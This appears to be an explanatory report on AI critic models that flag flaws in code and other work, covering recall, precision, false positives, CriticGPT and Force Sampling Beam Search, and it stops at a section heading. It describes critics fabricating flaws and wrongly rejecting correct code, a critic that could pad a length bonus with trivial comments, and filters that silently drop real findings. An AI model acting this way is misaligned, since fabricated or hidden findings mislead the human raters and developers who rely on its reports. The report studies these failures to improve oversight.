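# Search, filtering and voting methods for balancing real and fabricated flaws in AI-written critiques

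## What does a critic gain and lose by flagging more problems?

A critic is a language model that reads a task and an answer to it and writes down the answer's flaws. The answer may be a computer program, a summary, a scientific paper or a set of company accounts. Developers build critics because people often miss the flaws in a capable model's work. This is a particular problem in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare a model's responses and the developer trains the model towards the ones they prefer. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4's mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) explains that as ChatGPT's mistakes become subtler, the people who rate its responses find them harder to spot. A rater who misses an error may reward the model for making it.

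In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained models to critique summaries. People looking for flaws in those summaries found about 50% more when they were shown the critiques. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) applied the idea to code in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, with a critic named CriticGPT. Engineers now use critics routinely. By October 2025, OpenAI's code reviewer was handling more than 100,000 external pull requests (proposed changes to a shared code base) a day, according to *A Practical Approach to Verifying Code at Scale* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2025).

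Critics also invent problems, which can waste the reader's time and put errors into the training data. OpenAI found that raters sometimes make labelling mistakes after reading about a problem that does not exist.

### What counts as a flaw

A *critique* is one full output of a critic. It usually contains several *flagged claims*, each a statement that something specific is wrong. CriticGPT, for instance, quotes passages from the answer and comments on each one.

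Researchers define a single claim differently. *Twice-Told Critiques* (2026), a study of peer reviews, defines a claim as a distinct problem that a paper's authors would answer with one fix or reply, and merges restatements of the same problem. *The Critique of Critique* (2024) divides critiques more finely, into the smallest pieces of information that make sense on their own, so counts from the two schemes are not comparable.

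One of OpenAI's examples is a Python function that should open files only inside a folder named "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checked whether the file's path begins with those characters, so a path such as "/safedir_old/notes.txt" would pass. A critic that points this out has found a real flaw. A claim that a variable needs a clearer name may be true, but it is a *nitpick*, too minor to be useful. A claim that the code never opens the file would be a *fabricated flaw* (many papers write "hallucinated"), because the code does open it.

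Three measures recur in the research. *Recall* is the share of real flaws that the critic flags. *Precision* is the share of flagged claims that are real flaws, so both nitpicks and fabrications lower it. The *false-positive rate* is the share of sound pieces of work in which the critic flags a problem.

### Why real and fabricated flaws rise together

McAleese and colleagues found that the chance of catching a given bug increases with the number of claims in a critique, and that longer critiques are also likelier to contain nitpicks and fabrications. Simple probability accounts for much of this. Suppose that each claim has a 15% chance of naming one particular bug and a 10% chance of being fabricated, independently of the other claims. A critique with three claims then catches the bug 39% of the time and contains at least one fabricated flaw 27% of the time. With ten claims the figures are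 80% and 65%. (For *n* claims, each with chance *q*, the chance of at least one is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ.)

Real critics probably do worse than this sketch as their lists grow. An answer has a limited number of real flaws, and a critic that lists the most obvious ones first will run out of them, but it can keep inventing problems for as long as it writes. If the answer is sound, every problem the critic lists is a nitpick or a fabrication. Saunders and colleagues designed their critic to produce a critique even of a perfect answer, and they trained the same model to judge separately whether an answer has any flaws and whether a given critique is valid.

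Recall alone therefore reveals little. *FinVerBench* (Panda, 2026) tested language models on company financial statements, some intact and some with an injected numerical error. In nine of fourteen complete runs, the model flagged 95% to 100% of the intact statements. A model that flags every statement has perfect recall, but its flags don't help an auditor decide which accounts to check first.

High recall does not require heavy flagging, however, and critics differ in more than the number of problems they flag. One of Panda's fourteen runs caught every injected error with no false alarms on the intact statements, although recall fell to 79% once Panda rounded the figures in a realistic way. Critics of scientific papers differ just as much. In *PRISM* (2026), a benchmark for AI peer reviewers, Reviewer2 had the highest recall and a fabrication rate of only about 3.6%, compared with about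 16.2% for CycleReviewer.

### How the rarity of flaws changes precision

Suppose a critic reviews 100 answers, 20 of which contain one flaw each. It catches 14 of the 20 flaws and wrongly flags 10 of the 80 sound answers. Its recall is 14/20, or 70%, and its false-positive rate is 10/80, or 12.5%. It has flagged 24 answers in total, so its precision, measured per answer, is 14/24, or about 58%.

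If the same critic reads 100 answers of which only 5 are flawed, and its error rates stay the same, it catches 3.5 of the flawed answers on average and wrongly flags about 12 of the 95 sound ones. Its precision falls to about 23% only because fewer of the answers are flawed.

| Flawed answers in 100 | Flaws caught (recall 70%) | Sound answers wrongly flagged (rate 12.5%) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
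| 50 | 35 | 6.3 | 85% |
| 20 | 14 | 10 | 58% |
| 5 | 3.5 | 11.9 | 23% |

If *p* is the share of flawed items, *r* the recall and *f* the false-positive rate, then precision = *rp* / (*rp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). When flaws are rare enough, *f*(1 − *p*) exceeds *rp*, so even a small false-positive rate produces more false alarms than catches.

*HALLMARK* (Kim, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) tests tools that look for invented references in scientific papers, using a benchmark in which more than half of the references are faulty. Gemini 2.5 Pro detected 47.6% of the faulty references and wrongly flagged 5.0% of the valid ones, a precision of about 92%. If only 2% of references were faulty, its precision at the same rates would be about 16%. Claude Opus 4.7 detected 90.6% but wrongly flagged 15.4%, so its precision would be about 11% if 2% were faulty. Because precision depends on how common faulty references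 are, Kim and colleagues base their main comparison on recall and the false-positive rate, which do not.

Code review is a less extreme case. Shen, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?*, had Claude models review 90 patches (small code changes) that had all passed a benchmark's tests. After stricter tests and a later check of the labels, 55 patches were labelled wrong and 35 correct. Claude Opus 5.5, at its high effort setting, rejected 30 of the wrong patches and 2 of the correct ones, so 94% of its rejections were right. But only about 16.7% of all test-passing patches for the same software, Django, are wrong by the stricter tests. If the model rejected wrong and correct patches at the same rates in that larger group, about 66% of its rejections would be right. The labels are also open to dispute, because for 32 of the 55 patches labelled wrong, the original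 request may not require what the failing test checks.

These conversions assume that recall and the false-positive rate stay the same when flaws become rarer. That assumption will often be optimistic, since flaws that survive earlier checks tend to be harder to detect.

### Claims, critiques and items

Researchers count results by single claim, by whole critique, and by item under review, and the invented critic's results differ at each level. Suppose that each of its 14 successful critiques names the real flaw, and that 7 of them also add two fabricated flaws. The critic reports one fabricated flaw in each of the 10 wrongly flagged answers and nothing in the remaining 76.

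- Per item, 14 of 24 flagged answers are truly flawed, a precision of 58%.
- Per claim, the critic has made 38 claims, of which 14 are real flaws, a precision of 37%.
- Per critique, 17 of the 24 critiques that flag anything contain at least one fabrication, or 71%. Over all 100 answers the share is 17%.

All of these figures are correct. A rater who only has to accept or reject an answer cares mostly about the first, while a programmer who must investigate every comment cares about the second. The per-critique figure penalizes long critiques the most, because one fabrication among ten good claims counts the same as one fabrication alone. McAleese and colleagues counted this way, asking raters to score from 1 to 7 whether a critique contained any fake problems.

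A critic can make mostly useful comments and still miss most of the known flaws. *CR-Bench-v2* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) tested code reviewers on 174 pull requests, each with one known defect. It measured the share of pull requests in which at least one comment identified the known defect, and the usefulness rate, which is the share of all comments that either identified the known defect or made some other valid suggestion. Google's Gemini Code Assist scored 78.0% on usefulness but found only 8.1% of the known defects. Somebody who read only its comments would think well of it, even though it would be a poor choice for stopping bugs. The usefulness rate is also a looser measure than precision, because it counts valid suggestions about style.

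Conversely, two critics can have nearly equal item-level scores but differ in usefulness. When GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2 reviewed the code and then revised their own reviews, they found nearly the same share of known defects (33.7% and 33.0%), but GPT-5-mini's usefulness rate was 17 points lower.

Figures from live use also mix the levels. Trębacz and colleagues report that OpenAI's reviewer leaves comments on 36% of the pull requests that its Codex coding system writes alone, and that 46% of those comments lead to a code change. The first figure is item-level and the second is claim-level. The second only roughly measures precision, since an author can ignore a sound comment or act on a nitpick.

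Item-level counting can also give credit to a critic that flags a flawed item for the wrong reason. Dong (2026), in *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, gave an AI auditor 25 scientific reports whose results were wrong but consistent with their own records. The auditor flagged 23, and in 21 of those it made a sound finding about the actual fault.

The rule for turning a list of claims into a verdict matters even more. Dong counted an item as flagged if the auditor graded any finding a "blocker", serious enough to stop the work, in any of eight readings. Under that rule, one model had a recall of 30.0% on faulty programs and flagged 16.0% of correct ones, while a second, stronger model had a recall of 3.6% and flagged 3.3% of correct ones. When Dong counted every finding, including minor ones, the order reversed. The stronger model's recall rose to 59.1% and it flagged 34.0% of correct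 programs, compared with 34.5% and 19.3% for the first model. Much of the apparent difference in skill came from how readily each model used the label "blocker".

At every level, someone also has to know which flaws are real, and the answer key may be incomplete. In *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026), a study of models that check answers against source documents, reviewers re-examined 25 flags that the labels had counted as false positives. None was a false alarm, and in 22 cases the model had found a different, real error that the labels did not cover. Dong also found that the auditor flagged real defects in items that were meant to be clean. The sample of 25 is small, but a published fabrication rate may well count some real flaws as fabricated.

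### Decoding, selection and the frontier

A critic's *operating point* is the pair of numbers, recall and precision (or recall and false-positive rate), that it produces at one setting. *OpenCodeReview* (2026) compares the claim-level operating points of its own code-review tool with those of Anthropic's Claude Code. Two Claude Code set-ups reached 23–29% recall at 7–8% precision, while versions of the *OpenCodeReview* tool reached 12–20% recall at 25–38% precision. Neither group beats the other on both measures. A third Claude Code set-up, with 13% recall at 16% precision, had lower precision than any version of the tool and recall near the bottom of the tool's range.

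A method's *frontier* is the set of best operating points it can reach as its setting varies. The setting can be as simple as a sentence in the prompt. Trębacz and colleagues varied their reviewer's instructions from reporting only the most critical and certain faults to sharing as many findings as possible. As the instructions moved toward sharing more, recall rose and precision fell.

Developers can also adjust a finished critic without retraining it, by changing how its text is decoded or by selecting from its output. *Decoding* is the procedure that turns a model's next-word probabilities into text. It usually involves chance, so the same critic can write different critiques of the same answer. A developer can make the critic continue past the point where it would have stopped, or explore several continuations and pursue the promising ones. Force Sampling Beam Search, the search method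 in the CriticGPT study, does both. *Selection* works on critiques or claims that already exist. A developer can keep the critique that scores highest with a reward model (a model trained on human ratings to give a critique a single quality score), drop claims in which the critic has little confidence, or keep only claims that recur across several sampled critiques.

The central question about each method is whether it moves the frontier outward or only moves the critic along it. Moving along the frontier means catching more real flaws but fabricating more, or fabricating less but missing more real flaws. Moving it outward means catching more real flaws at the same rate of fabrication, or fabricating less at the same recall. If the hypothetical critic's recall rose from 70% to 80% while its false-positive rate doubled from 12.5% to 25%, it might only be flagging problems more readily. The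 same gain in recall with the false-positive rate still at 12.5% would be a real improvement.

A filter that discards flags at random is a useful baseline. If it removed the flags from half of the hypothetical critic's flagged answers, the false-positive rate would fall to about 6%, but recall would also fall, to 35%, and precision would stay at 58%. To do better, a filter needs a signal that distinguishes real flaws from fabricated ones.

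## How can a better critic be told apart from one that merely flags more?

A better critic catches more real flaws at the same false-positive rate. But changing a critic's model or prompt usually changes recall and the false-positive rate together, so the developer has to work out how much of any extra recall came from flagging more.

### Comparing critics at the same false-positive rate

Weather forecasters face the same problem, since lowering the threshold for a frost warning catches more frosts but raises more false alarms. Plotting recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold gives the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. In *Spatial Aggregation of ROC and Precision-Recall Curves*, Pic, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say that one forecast *dominates* another if its curve is at least as high everywhere and higher somewhere. If the curves cross, the better forecast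 depends on how many false alarms the user will accept.

The same test works for critics if their recall is compared at a fixed false-positive rate and the comparison is repeated at other rates. A single recall and false-positive rate from each critic is much weaker evidence. Even if one critic has both higher recall and a lower false-positive rate, the curves of recall against false-positive rate may cross elsewhere.

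Few critics have a threshold that a developer can set to any value, but a developer can get intermediate results by choosing between two settings at random. If a critic uses a strict setting on a random half of the answers and a loose setting on the rest, its expected recall and false-positive rate both fall halfway between those of the two settings. By changing the shares, the developer can reach any point on the straight line between the two settings on a plot of recall against false-positive rate. This takes no skill, so the line serves as a baseline. Flagging nothing (0% on both measures) and flagging everything (100% on both) are also possible settings, and neither requires a critic.

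Suppose a new prompt moves the hypothetical critic from 70% recall and a 12.5% false-positive rate to 80% and 25%. With the old prompt, the developer could also have reached a 25% false-positive rate by randomly flagging one in seven of the answers the critic had left unflagged, which would have raised recall to about 74%. The new prompt's recall is higher than that, so its extra flags carry some information. But the old prompt might have done just as well if the developer had asked for longer lists. To find out whether the new prompt has moved the frontier outward, the developer would need to measure the old prompt's recall at a 25% false-positive rate.

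### Why precision is harder to compare

The straight-line rule fails when precision replaces the false-positive rate. The table shows two settings of a critic that reads 100 answers, 20 of them flawed, and the expected result of using each setting on a random half of the answers.

| Setting | Flaws caught | False alarms | Recall | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strict | 8 | 4 | 40% | 5% | 67% |
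| Loose | 16 | 32 | 80% | 40% | 33% |
| Half of each | 12 | 18 | 60% | 22.5% | 40% |

The mixture's recall and false-positive rate are exact averages of the two settings' values. Its precision is 40%, below the 50% average of their precisions (67% and 33%), because the loose setting produces most of the flags. A straight line between the two settings on a chart of precision against recall therefore overstates what mixing can achieve, as *Federated Computation of ROC and PR Curves* (2025) also notes. A new method with 60% recall and 45% precision would fall below that line and look like a failure, even though it beats the mixture.

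The choice of chart does not change which critic dominates, as long as both read the same items. Pic and colleagues derive this from a 2006 result by Davis and Goadrich. But precision can make a weak critic look better than it is when flaws are common. *Unachievable Region in Precision-Recall Space and Its Effect on Empirical Evaluation* (2012) uses the example of 100 positive and 200 negative items. If the positives are flawed and the negatives are sound, a critic that catches 60 flaws will have a precision of at least 23%, however bad its judgement, because it can raise at most 200 false alarms.

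### How F1 rewards longer lists

Many papers combine precision and recall into one score, F1, which is their harmonic mean: 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall). A critic with 60% precision and 20% recall has an F1 of 0.30. If it writes longer lists and moves to 40% precision and 50% recall, its F1 rises by almost half, to 0.44. With 100 real flaws to find, it now names 50 instead of 20, but its false claims rise from about 13 to 75. The critic may only have moved along the same precision-recall frontier.

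If a critic makes *N* claims, *T* of which name different real flaws, and there are *M* real flaws, then F1 = 2*T* / (*N* + *M*). Adding a batch of claims raises the score whenever the share that name new real flaws is more than half the current F1. A critic with an F1 of 0.30 can therefore raise its score by adding a batch in which only 16% of the claims name new real flaws.

F1 also gives a missed flaw and a false claim equal weight, which may not match how much each harms the reader. A developer who knows how harmful each error is can compare settings directly. *What the F-measure doesn't measure* (2015) points out that settings with the same total harm lie on a straight line on the ROC chart, and that the lines for different totals are parallel.

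### Two auditors whose ranking reverses

In Dong's study of AI auditors, the stronger of two models had recall 26.4 points lower than the other when only "blocker" findings counted, but higher recall when all findings counted. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote solutions to 540 short Python problems, and each was run against visible and hidden tests. The 110 solutions that passed the visible tests but failed the hidden ones counted as defective, and 150 of those that passed both counted as correct. The auditor read the specification, the visible tests and the solution, but not the hidden tests. The study is a single-author preprint that has not been peer reviewed, and an AI agent designed it, ran it and wrote it up under Dong's direction.

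Under both rules, the model with the higher recall also had the higher false-positive rate. Dong says the study cannot rank the models at the same false-positive rate.

Randomly mixing a loose rule (every finding counts) with a strict rule (only "blocker" findings count) allows a rough comparison of the two models at the same false-positive rate. Dong mentions this option but did not carry it out. If the stronger model used the loose rule on a random 41% of the solutions and the strict rule on the others, its false-positive rate would be 16.0%, the same as the first model's under the strict rule. Its recall would be about 27%, compared with the first model's 30.0%. If the mixture were adjusted to match the first model's false-positive rate under the loose rule, 19.3%, the stronger model's recall would be about 33%, compared with the first model's 34.5%. These gaps are small compared with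 the uncertainty in the figures. The 95% interval around the first model's 30.0% runs from 20.0% to 40.7%. At these false-positive rates, there is little sign that either model is better.

The number of readings also favoured the first model. Its eight readings of a solution varied, so together they could catch more. The stronger model mostly repeated itself because it ran at temperature 0, which removes most of the randomness from decoding. With one reading, the gap shrank from 26.4 points to 10.1.

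A third auditor, GPT-6 Astra, provides better evidence of an improved trade-off between recall and false positives. When each model had four readings, GPT-6 Astra's recall was 11.5 points higher than the first model's (interval 2.9 to 21.3), and its false-positive rate was 0.3 points lower (interval 3.8 lower to 3.4 higher). This comparison was exploratory, and GPT-6 Astra also reviewed the study's reports, so the result needs an independent check.

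### Prompts as a dial

Dong also added one sentence to the auditor's rulebook that told it to find what the visible tests do not cover. Recall rose from 30.0% to 60.9%, and the false-positive rate rose from 16.0% to 36.7%.

Flagging extra solutions at random until the false-positive rate reached 36.7% would have raised recall only to about 47%, so the sentence directed the auditor towards real defects. Even so, the new rulebook seems to have moved the auditor along an existing trade-off between recall and false positives rather than improved that trade-off. A random mixture of the old and new rulebooks would reach about 35% recall at a false-positive rate of 19.3%. The auditor had already reached almost that point (34.5% recall) with the old rulebook when Dong counted every finding. The new rulebook also put the first model close to the stronger model's loose setting, which had 59.1% recall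 at a false-positive rate of 34.0%.

More flags did not clearly lead to better code either. In a separate experiment, the model that wrote the code revised it once after a single audit. With the extra sentence in the auditor's rulebook, the share of solutions that passed the hidden tests was 5.4 percentage points higher, but the interval ran from −0.9 to +12.1 points.

A change of wording can also remove flags that were nearly worthless. Dong tested the auditor on SciCode, a benchmark that divides research problems into steps, using 81 defective and 150 correct programs that each implement one step. The first version of the task opened with the whole research problem, and the auditor sometimes objected that a single step did not solve all of it. When the second version named the step as the thing to check, the false-positive rate fell from 68.7% to 36.0%, and recall fell from 87.7% to 72.8%.

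The new wording lowered recall, so it is not better on both measures. But if the reworded auditor also rejected a random half of the programs it accepts, its false-positive rate would return to about 68.7% and its recall would be about 87%, almost the same as with the original wording. The original wording's additional rejections were therefore hardly better than random. An objection that a step does not solve the whole problem applies equally to correct and defective steps, which would explain the pattern. But some of the labels may be wrong, because an independent audit of SciCode found contradictory specifications and tests that reject correct solutions.

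### When asking for explanations makes a critic reject more

Developers often ask a critic to explain its verdict, hoping it will reason more carefully. Jin and Chen (2026) tested this in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*. They paired a correct solution with a buggy one for each of more than 700 programming tasks from three benchmarks. Five models judged whether each program met its written requirement, without running it. The shortest prompt asked only for a yes or no, a longer one also asked for an explanation, and the full prompt added a request for a fix if the answer was no.

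Jin and Chen treat acceptance as the positive result, so their false negatives are called false positives here. The table converts some of their results to this report's terms.

| Model and benchmark | Change of prompt | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, HumanEval | Short to full | 97.6% → 100% | 26.2% → 73.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, HumanEval | Short to full | 97.6% → 99.4% | 26.2% → 36.0% |
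| Gemini 2.0 Flash, HumanEval | Short to explanation | 91.5% → 92.7% | 25.6% → 23.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, QuixBugs | Short to full | 72.5% → 70.0% | 52.5% → 77.5% |

With the full prompt, GPT-4o caught the 4 buggy HumanEval programs it had previously missed, but it also rejected 120 correct programs, up from 43. Randomly rejecting the same share of the programs it had previously accepted would have caught two or three of those four. On MBPP, its false-positive rate rose from 35.9% to 87.9%.

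The other rows show that a longer prompt does not always have this effect. Gemini improved slightly on both measures when the prompt required an explanation, while Llama got worse on both with the full prompt. These models are old by late 2026, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current critics, but a developer still cannot assume that a longer prompt only makes a critic stricter.

Jin and Chen sorted 4,190 explanations for rejecting correct code and found that most were fabrications rather than nitpicks. The model claimed a logic error in 48.2% of them and invented a requirement in another 14.1%. Complaints about style and efficiency were rare.

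Jin and Chen then added a filter that runs code. When a model rejected a program and proposed a fix, the filter ran both versions on the benchmark's tests and on extra tests written by GPT-4o. It overturned the rejection if the original passed and the fix either behaved the same way or failed. On HumanEval, the average false-positive rate across the five models fell from 54.8% to 16.3%. GPT-4o's fell from 70.7% to 23.2%, while its recall fell only from 100% to 98.2%. Randomly discarding enough of its rejections to reach the same false-positive rate would have cut its recall to about 33%.

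This is a large outward move, but it relies on information the critic did not have. Correct solutions in these benchmarks should pass the benchmark's own tests, so the filter had access to something close to the answer key. Where the tests were weaker, as in QuixBugs, recall fell by 2.5 points for most of the models. A team with good tests could use such a filter, but it would have less need for a critic to judge whether the code works.

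### Errors in the answer key

These comparisons all assume that the labels are right. In another of Dong's experiments, the auditor read 74 small scientific reports that were meant to be free of faults and flagged 12. A check of each flag found that 8 were correct. Some of the reports, for example, stated that a program had run on the inputs in a particular file, when the inputs were written into the program's test call. The apparent false-positive rate was 16%, but only 4 of the 74 reports, about 5%, were wrongly flagged.

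The same check gave a different result for the Python solutions, with little evidence that the auditor's false positives were real bugs the benchmark had missed. In a fresh run, the auditor flagged 20 of the 150 correct solutions. Dong ran each flagged solution alongside the benchmark's reference solution, using the inputs mentioned in the auditor's findings. The outputs differed in 2 cases and agreed in 9. In the other 9, the findings contained no usable input, so the check could not settle them.

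"Defective" labels can be wrong too. Three of the auditor models missed 57 of the 110 defective solutions in every reading. Two AI raters judged that in 44 of these, the written specification did not settle what the hidden tests expected. An auditor can hardly be expected to catch violations of unstated requirements, so low recall on such items is partly due to the benchmark. However, one of the raters was the agent that ran the study, and no human checked the ratings.

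An incomplete list of flaws can reverse the ranking of two critics. Suppose a paper has 15 real flaws, of which the answer key lists 10. Both critics name 8 of the listed flaws. Critic A also names 1 unlisted flaw and invents 3, while critic B names 4 unlisted flaws and invents 2. Measured against the key, A has a precision of 8/12, or 67%, and B has 8/14, or 57%. With a complete key, A would have 75% and B 86%. B scores lower on the incomplete key because the real flaws missing from it are counted as false positives. To guard against this, evaluators can inspect a sample of each critic's supposed false positives without knowing which critic made them.

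### Too few cases

Even with perfect labels, a measured difference between two critics may be due to chance. Kwon (2026) gives an example in *We Fixed the Scorer First*, a single-author preprint about Kwon's own code-review system. Kwon planted a defect in each of 8 files and ran each of several versions of the system three times per file. A version that reviewed the code once found the planted defect in 14 of 24 runs, compared with 22 for a version that reviewed it twice.

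Fisher's exact test gives p = 0.017, meaning that a gap at least this large would arise about 1.7% of the time if the two versions were equally good. But the test assumes that the 24 runs were independent, and they were not, because repeated runs on the same file tended to agree. Across the four systems in the study, in 21 of the 32 combinations of system and file, the three runs either all found the flaw or all missed it.

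Kwon therefore repeated the comparison with the file as the unit of analysis. The two versions differed on 5 of the 8 files, and the two-pass version did better on all 5. If the versions were equally good, each difference would be equally likely to favour either version. All five would favour the same version in 2 of the 32 possible arrangements, so p = 0.0625. Correcting for the four such comparisons Kwon made raises p to 0.25.

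The second pass may not have caused most of the gap. Three versions of the system had identical stored prompts for the first pass, yet that pass alone found the defect in 14, 15 and 20 of the 24 runs. The version that ended at 22 had already reached 20 after the first pass. Its second pass added only two catches, both in the same file, and lost none.

The remedy is to test the critic on more files. Kwon calculates that if the better version wins on 60% of files and never loses, a study needs 12 files to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If it wins on only 30%, the study needs 25. Extra runs on the same 8 files would measure the critic's performance on those files more accurately but reveal little about how it performs on others. Dong's 110 defective solutions came from only 56 programming problems, a similar limitation that its intervals account for.

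### Checking the claims that a filter deletes

Kwon points out that precision covers only the claims left after filtering, so a developer can raise it by deleting claims that are more likely than average to be wrong. Any real flaws among the deleted claims disappear from the report without affecting precision.

For example, suppose a critic makes 40 claims, 20 of them real, and a filter deletes 10 fabricated claims and 8 real ones. Precision rises from 50% to 55% (12 of 22), but the reader loses 40% of the real flaws the critic found. On a benchmark, this loss would appear as lower recall. In everyday use nobody has a full list of the real flaws, so the developer sees only the improvement in precision.

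The developer can detect the problem by inspecting a sample of the deleted claims. In this example, 44% of the deleted claims are real. If the filter deleted claims at random, about 50% would be real, so it is only slightly better than chance. The check takes some work, but nobody has to find the flaws that the critic missed.

Kwon's system must re-examine what it dropped before it marks a review as complete. Kwon supports this step mainly by argument. The only direct evidence is an anecdote in which requiring two models from different families to agree before accepting a claim lowered the error rate but also cut the yield from 8 to 6. Kwon also cites a production code-review tool whose instructions favour keeping doubtful comments, because nobody will learn that a correct one was removed. That tool keeps no record of the comments it deletes, so its users cannot check how many were right.

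## How does Force Sampling Beam Search work, and what did it achieve?

Force Sampling Beam Search (FSBS) makes a critic model write more comments than it otherwise would and uses a reward model to choose among the resulting critiques. McAleese and colleagues introduced it in 2024 as the last stage of CriticGPT, OpenAI's critic for ChatGPT's code. Developers can use it to adjust the length of critiques after training. Its performance depends on how well the reward model distinguishes good critiques from bad ones.

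### How OpenAI trained the critic and the reward model

CriticGPT and the versions of ChatGPT in the study started from the same GPT-4 checkpoint (a saved copy of a partly trained model). Contractors from the pool that OpenAI used to train ChatGPT rated CriticGPT's critiques. They reported a median of five years' experience with Python.

For most of the training examples, a contractor inserted a subtle bug into code that ChatGPT had written, then described the bug as if they had found it in a code review. In one case, a function that should return *n* separate empty lists instead returns *n* references to a single list, so a change to one appears in all of them. Contractors also ran a critic on the altered code, and OpenAI asked them to check that it missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. OpenAI did not strictly enforce this rule, but McAleese and colleagues say it made the bugs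 noticeably subtler.

The same contractor then compared four critiques of the altered code. Models had written three, and the fourth was the contractor's own description of the bug. For each critique, the contractor scored from 1 to 7 whether it caught the inserted bug, whether it missed any clear and severe problem, and whether it contained at least one nitpick or fake problem. They also rated how concise it was and how good it was overall compared with the other three. OpenAI told them to favour accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques that avoided nitpicks.

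The reward model learned to predict only the contractors' overall ranking, so its score already reflects how they weighed finding more flaws against inventing fewer. OpenAI then used reinforcement learning to train CriticGPT to write critiques that this reward model scores highly. FSBS uses the reward model again to choose among the trained critic's outputs.

Inserting bugs made the critiques easier to rate. Contractors agreed more often on whether a critique had caught the known bug than on whether it was comprehensive or contained nitpicks. When McAleese and colleagues trained critics only on unaltered code, the critics did much worse in automated tests. The researchers suspect that less consistent ratings produced a worse reward model.

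A known bug gives the contractor something to look for in each critique, but it does not tell them whether the critique's other claims are true. McAleese and colleagues note that contractors may struggle to check obscure claims. The reward model therefore probably had better evidence about caught bugs than about fabricated ones.

### Two sets of flawed code

McAleese and colleagues tested their critics on two sets of answers. The first, Human Inserted Bugs, contained altered code that they had kept out of training. The second, Human Detected Bugs, contained ChatGPT answers that had received a low score from an earlier rater, who had also pointed out a clear problem.

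The inserted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find. The detected bugs were more natural because they were ChatGPT's own mistakes, but they were also easier because a person had already found each one. CriticGPT trained mostly on inserted bugs, so the detected set better tests whether its skill carries over to ordinary errors. Neither set represents the natural errors that people miss, which are the ones raters most need help with.

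Both sets contain only flawed answers, so the study cannot measure a false-positive rate. It measures fabrication only by whether critiques of flawed code also contain false claims.

### The search step by step

Each comment in a CriticGPT critique follows a "highlight", the study's term for a passage quoted from the answer. The critique of the "/safedir" function, for example, has three such comments. One describes the real security flaw. The other two are about how the code opens files and prints error messages, and McAleese and colleagues say these two comments overstate the severity of the issues. The critique ends with a general remark that the developer must address the issues.

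Beam search is a family of methods that extend several partial texts at once, keep the most promising and discard the rest. FSBS applies the idea to whole comments:

1. The program types the characters that open a quotation, so the critic has to quote part of the answer. The critic then writes four different continuations (*n* = 4), each of which is a complete critique.
2. The reward model scores the critiques, and the program keeps the best two (*k* = 2).
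3. The program removes the marker that ends each of these two critiques. If the last paragraph contains no quotation, as with the general remark above, the program deletes that too. It then opens another quotation, so the critic must comment on something else.
4. The critic writes four continuations of each surviving critique. The program repeats the scoring, selection and extension until it has completed four rounds (*d* = 4).
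5. The program pools the critiques from all four rounds and picks one as the final output.

The first round starts from a single blank critique and produces 4 candidates. Each of the other three rounds extends each of 2 critiques in 4 ways, producing 8 candidates. The total is 4 + 3 × 8 = 28. In general, the search produces *n* candidates in the first round and *nk* in each of the remaining *d* − 1 rounds, or *n*[*k*(*d* − 1) + 1] in total.

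A critique can contain more comments than there were rounds, because the critic may write several comments before stopping each time the program opens a quotation. With ChatGPT as the critic, some search settings produced an average of seven quoted passages after only four rounds.

The final pool includes critiques that the program did not extend, so a good short critique from the first round can still win if every longer version of it is worse. In that case, the program discards the comments it forced the critic to add.

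The search cannot return an empty critique, because the program opens a quotation at the start and every candidate therefore contains at least one quoted passage. If an answer were sound, the critic would normally still have to criticize something. The results do not reflect this problem because the test sets contained no sound answers. A developer could avoid it by adding an empty critique to the pool, if the reward model could score one sensibly, or by first using a separate model to check whether the answer has any flaws.

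### How the length modifier picks a critique

The program chooses the candidate with the highest value of

rm_score + LENGTH_MODIFIER × num_highlights

Here rm_score is the reward model's score, num_highlights is the number of quoted passages, and LENGTH_MODIFIER is a number that the developer sets. A positive modifier gives longer critiques a bonus, a negative one would penalize them, and with a modifier of zero the choice depends only on rm_score.

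As an invented example, suppose the best candidates for one answer have two, four, five and six quoted passages. The second column shows their scores, and the columns after it show those scores with the length bonus added, for three values of the modifier.

| Quoted passages | Reward score | Modifier 0 | Modifier 0.3 | Modifier 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | **1.0** | 1.6 | 2.2 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | **1.7** | 2.9 |
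| 5 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 6 | −0.6 | −0.6 | 1.2 | **3.0** |

As the modifier rises, the choice moves from two passages to four and then to six. The first switch comes at 0.25, because going from two passages to four lowers the reward by 0.5 points, or 0.25 per passage. The second comes at 0.55, because going from four to six lowers the reward by 1.1 points.

No modifier selects the critique with five passages. It beats the four-passage critique only if the modifier is above 0.8, and it beats the six-passage critique only if the modifier is below 0.3. On a chart of reward score against number of passages, the five-passage critique's score of −0.3 is below the straight line between the other two, which has a height of −0.05 at five passages. A rule that adds a fixed bonus per passage can select only candidates on the outer edge of the plotted points, known as the convex hull. Another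 rule, such as taking the highest-scoring critique with at least five passages, would select the five-passage critique.

A longer critique wins only if each extra passage lowers the reward model's score, on average, by less than the modifier adds. The same modifier can therefore produce critiques of different lengths for different answers. Suppose the candidates for another answer have two, four and six passages and score 1.0, −0.8 and −2.0. Even with a modifier of 0.6, the two-passage critique would win, although the same modifier led to six passages for the first answer. If the reward model's scores reflect that an answer has few real flaws, this works better than asking for the same number of comments every time.

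The bonus depends on the number of quoted passages, so a critic can't increase it by making its comments wordier. But it could increase it by dividing one complaint between two quotations or by adding a trivial comment, and only the reward score would count against this. Beam search used length rewards before AI critics existed. *When to Finish?* (2018), a paper on text generation, describes search methods that reward each word and proposes a reward that stops growing once the text reaches an estimated best length.

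The program does not use the modifier in the earlier rounds, where it keeps critiques by reward score alone. A developer can therefore run the search once and compare several modifiers on the same 28 candidates, which takes little extra compute. However, a high modifier can only choose the longest critiques that the search has already found.

### What the reward model could add

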